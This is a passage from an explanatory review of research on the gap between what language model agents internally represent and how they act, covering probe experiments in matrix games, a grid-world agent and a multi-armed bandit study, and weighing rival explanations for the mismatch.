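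A more serious problem is that many of these games hardly require a belief about the opponent. In the paper's example prompt, B has a higher payoff than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 against 4.2, or 7.9 against 4.4). With random payoffs, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games. If opponents' strategies are spread evenly, as they were in the probing experiments, a player who ignored the history and assumed the opponent's two moves were equally likely would score about 87% of the way from random to optimal play. Much of Llama's shortfall must therefore come from failing to compare the payoffs written in the prompt, because failing to use its information about the opponent can't account for most of it.

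The probe in this test could also have computed the belief itself. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, probably because this only required counting moves. The same kind of predictor did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the probes' success on those two tasks is better evidence that the model did some computation itself.

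#### Changing the belief

Next, the researchers added the probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a different belief. They checked whether its action probabilities moved closer to those it had when that belief was true. In the matrix games this happened in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. Results were about at chance for gpt-oss in poker and for The Chameleon, where the edit relied on the same weak method of reading the secret word.

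Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The models made poor use of a belief even when they could read it in plain words, so the problem isn't only that information fails to travel from one part of the network to another.

One reason was that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was the best response was lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

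The models in these experiments had to reply with a single letter. Newer models did better, although the researchers could test only their stated beliefs because their activations weren't available. GPT-5.4 mini also answered without reasoning first, and the best response to its stated belief raised the payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games. This rose to 28.1% when the researchers added a third action. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little bias toward particular letters.

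### A walk through a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred the goal from the model's choices. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing before choosing a direction. The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

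#### Represented, reported and acted on

They trained probes on activations from just before and just after the written reasoning, and tested them on situations left out of training.

| Decoded fact | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

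The model could also answer questions about neighbouring walls, keys, doors and goals. In 33 situations connected with failures, the most common of its ten answers to a question was right at least 97% of the time. In three decisions it walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly said the way was blocked. Three is a small number of cases, and the questions required separate runs and may have drawn out information that the model hadn't used when it chose.

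To calculate a gap, Okcu and colleagues needed to know what the model valued. They fitted a function that assigns a value to every situation, and assumed that the model tends to choose moves that lead to higher-valued situations. A softmax over those values gives the probability of each move.

The researchers illustrate the gap with a constructed example in which the agent is unsure of its position. It moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. An agent that knew its exact position could choose the best move for that position and expect 5.34. The difference of 1.39 between 5.34 and 3.95 is due to uncertainty and doesn't count towards the gap, so an agent that is unsure of its position can make bad moves and still act consistently with its beliefs.

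Across all decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the decoded belief became less certain. In situations that weren't in the probes' training data, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's choices more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more precise idea of where it is.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inferred values, which described the model's behaviour poorly. They predicted 29.2% of choices in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from the value function's poor fit. A much more flexible function could hide real inconsistency, because any choice is optimal under some goal. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the gaps of 0.467 and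 0.268 are on different scales and may not be directly comparable.

In a separate experiment with a grid of four rooms, they fitted the same kind of function to the shortest route instead of the model's own moves, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They interpret this as evidence that the activations contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the model acts on. However, shortest routes are more regular than a language model's moves, so they would be easier to fit in any case with a function that can decode the agent's position.

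#### Changing the text or the activations

The researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move usually settled about halfway through. They recorded 682 changes of preference before it settled, along with the model's reports on six facts: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. At least one report switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes. All six reports stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one. The model may still have been mistaken about the route, which these questions didn't cover.

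Changing the written reasoning had a large effect. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave 60–67% probability to the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the one that belonged to the prompt. Adding one sentence that claimed a different move was correct redirected the model every time if it had so far given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

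Edits to the activations at the last dozen reasoning tokens had much less effect, even though a probe could predict from those activations how decided the model was. Pushing these activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, as often as a random push of the same size did. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

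An added sentence states the answer, and the model can refer back to it. After an edit to the last few tokens, the model can still use all the earlier text, so the edit's weak effect is less surprising. Neither intervention tests whether the choice depends on the model's beliefs about the grid, because the sentence supplied a conclusion and the edit pushed towards a move. A closer test would change the model's belief about whether there is a wall on the left and check whether the model stops moving left.

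### The right calculation and the wrong button

Doubts about probes don't apply when a model writes its beliefs down. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied models playing a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with different average rewards. The player has to balance trying unfamiliar buttons against pressing the best one found so far.

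A well-known solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It adds a bonus to each button's average reward and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. Suppose a player has pressed one button ten times for an average reward of 0.5 and another once for a reward of 0.3. In a standard version of the algorithm, the totals are about 1.19 and 2.49, so it picks the second button.

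Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps. In 87% of its responses, the totals it calculated pointed to the right button. But in those responses it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

This is clear evidence that a model can work out what a procedure recommends and then do something else. Whether it did badly again depends on the goal. It failed by the standard of its instructions, which were to follow UCB. But in games with 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma2 models lost less reward over 50 steps than UCB did, because 50 steps are too few to make up for the reward UCB loses by exploring so much. A model whose main goal was reward in a short game could have had a reason to ignore its own totals.

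The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before pressing a button, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that earned high rewards in the game. Both models lost less reward afterwards. The smallest also explored more and became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in the history. When a button had appeared up to ten more times in a row, the rate of copying fell from 70% to 35%, though it remained high after many repetitions. Giving the model an extra reward of 1 for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

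Schmied and colleagues say that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But the improvements they report are in reward and exploration, and they come from smaller models than the one whose calculations were checked. These results show that training can change how a model chooses, but not that the model became better at acting on its own calculations. An extra reward for untried buttons also gives the model a new reason to explore, whatever it has calculated. In another test, the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB once it had tried every button at the start, which suggests that it could choose well between options it knew and mainly had trouble trying new ones.

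### Rival explanations of a gap

A mismatch between a decoded belief and an action has at least four possible explanations, and several may apply at once.

#### Another goal

In the two-action game, a model whose goal is to maximise both players' total points should play A. Changing the payoffs would test whether a model has this goal. If the opponent's 9 points became 5, the expected totals would be 8.5 for A and 8.7 for B, so the model should switch to B. A model whose goal is to maximise only its own points would have no reason to switch. A switch at the predicted payoff, repeated across many games, would therefore be evidence that the model's goal includes the opponent's points.

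A belief reading can't show which of two goals a model has, because the reading is the same under either goal. It can help by confirming that the model's belief about its opponent stayed the same while the payoffs changed.

This explanation could apply to Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games. Their prompt said that players might adapt their strategies over time, although the opponents never did. A model that planned for later rounds could sensibly give up points now, but the researchers calculated the best response for the next move only. They considered whether training to follow instructions had given the models other objectives, and they tested models without that training. But they compared those models' beliefs and not their payoffs, so they didn't establish whether it had.

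#### A belief that the choice doesn't consult

A network may contain accurate information that it doesn't use to select the action. This explanation is more likely if editing the decoded belief doesn't change the choice but stating the same belief in the prompt does. The strategic games showed a weaker version of this pattern.

Sobotka and colleagues also included a case in which Llama didn't seem to need the decoded belief to choose well. When the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama still chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. They suggest that Llama may have worked directly from past moves and payoffs. Similarly, Othello-GPT can determine which moves are legal before it has computed the whole board.

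Decoding at several layers can show whether information is available early enough to affect an action. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, shortly before the model's next action became much easier to decode in layers 35 to 40. The information was therefore available when the model was forming its action. Calling it a belief also requires showing that the network used it, which takes an intervention.

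#### A reading of only part of the state

The probe may have found one estimate while the choice depended on another, or on a combination of several. In the two-action game, a model that wanted its own points and acted on a probability of 0.5 would be right to play A. This explanation would gain support if a richer reading predicted the choices that look like mistakes under the first reading, or if a broader edit changed actions that a narrow one couldn't. In the grid world, swapping a small part of the final activations never produced the intended move, while swapping all of them sometimes did. This result fits the explanation, but the larger swap may also have carried over the other decision's conclusion.

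Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would still be a belief–action gap, because the model had an accurate estimate in a form that its next steps could easily use, and didn't fully use it. They add that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on editing the activations. This is a good defence of the claim that the model wasted information, but it doesn't show that the model acted against its own belief. Its action may have fitted a less accurate belief that the probe missed.

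Reading more of the model's beliefs is more useful for testing this explanation than for testing the others. Researchers could find a second estimate that differs from the first in exactly the cases where the model seemed to choose badly. They would then have to compare both estimates with the model's choices to find out which one influenced them, and edit each estimate to confirm the answer.

#### A rule other than maximising

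A model might have the assumed goal and the decoded belief but still not always choose the action with the highest expected value. Under the softmax rule that Okcu and colleagues used to infer values, an agent that expects 3.8 from A and 5.1 from B still picks A 21% of the time, so its average gap is 0.21 × 1.3, or about 0.28. Even an agent that fitted their value function perfectly would show a gap, because they inferred the values by assuming that the agent chooses partly at random, then scored its choices against those of an agent that always maximises. If a model follows such a rule, its mistakes should become rarer as the difference in expected value between the options grows.

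Other rules ignore the payoffs. Gemma2 2B pressed the most frequent button up to 96% of the time when the history contained many repetitions of it. Llama favoured the letter A. Researchers can detect these habits by relabelling the options or changing how often each one appears while keeping the payoffs fixed. Reading the model's beliefs wouldn't reveal them, because its beliefs about the payoffs or the opponent needn't change.

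It isn't always easy to tell an odd rule from an odd goal, because one could describe Llama as wanting to choose A. But the two descriptions predict different behavior in new situations. A model that wanted to choose A might give up points to keep that letter among its options, while a model that chose A only out of habit would have no reason to.
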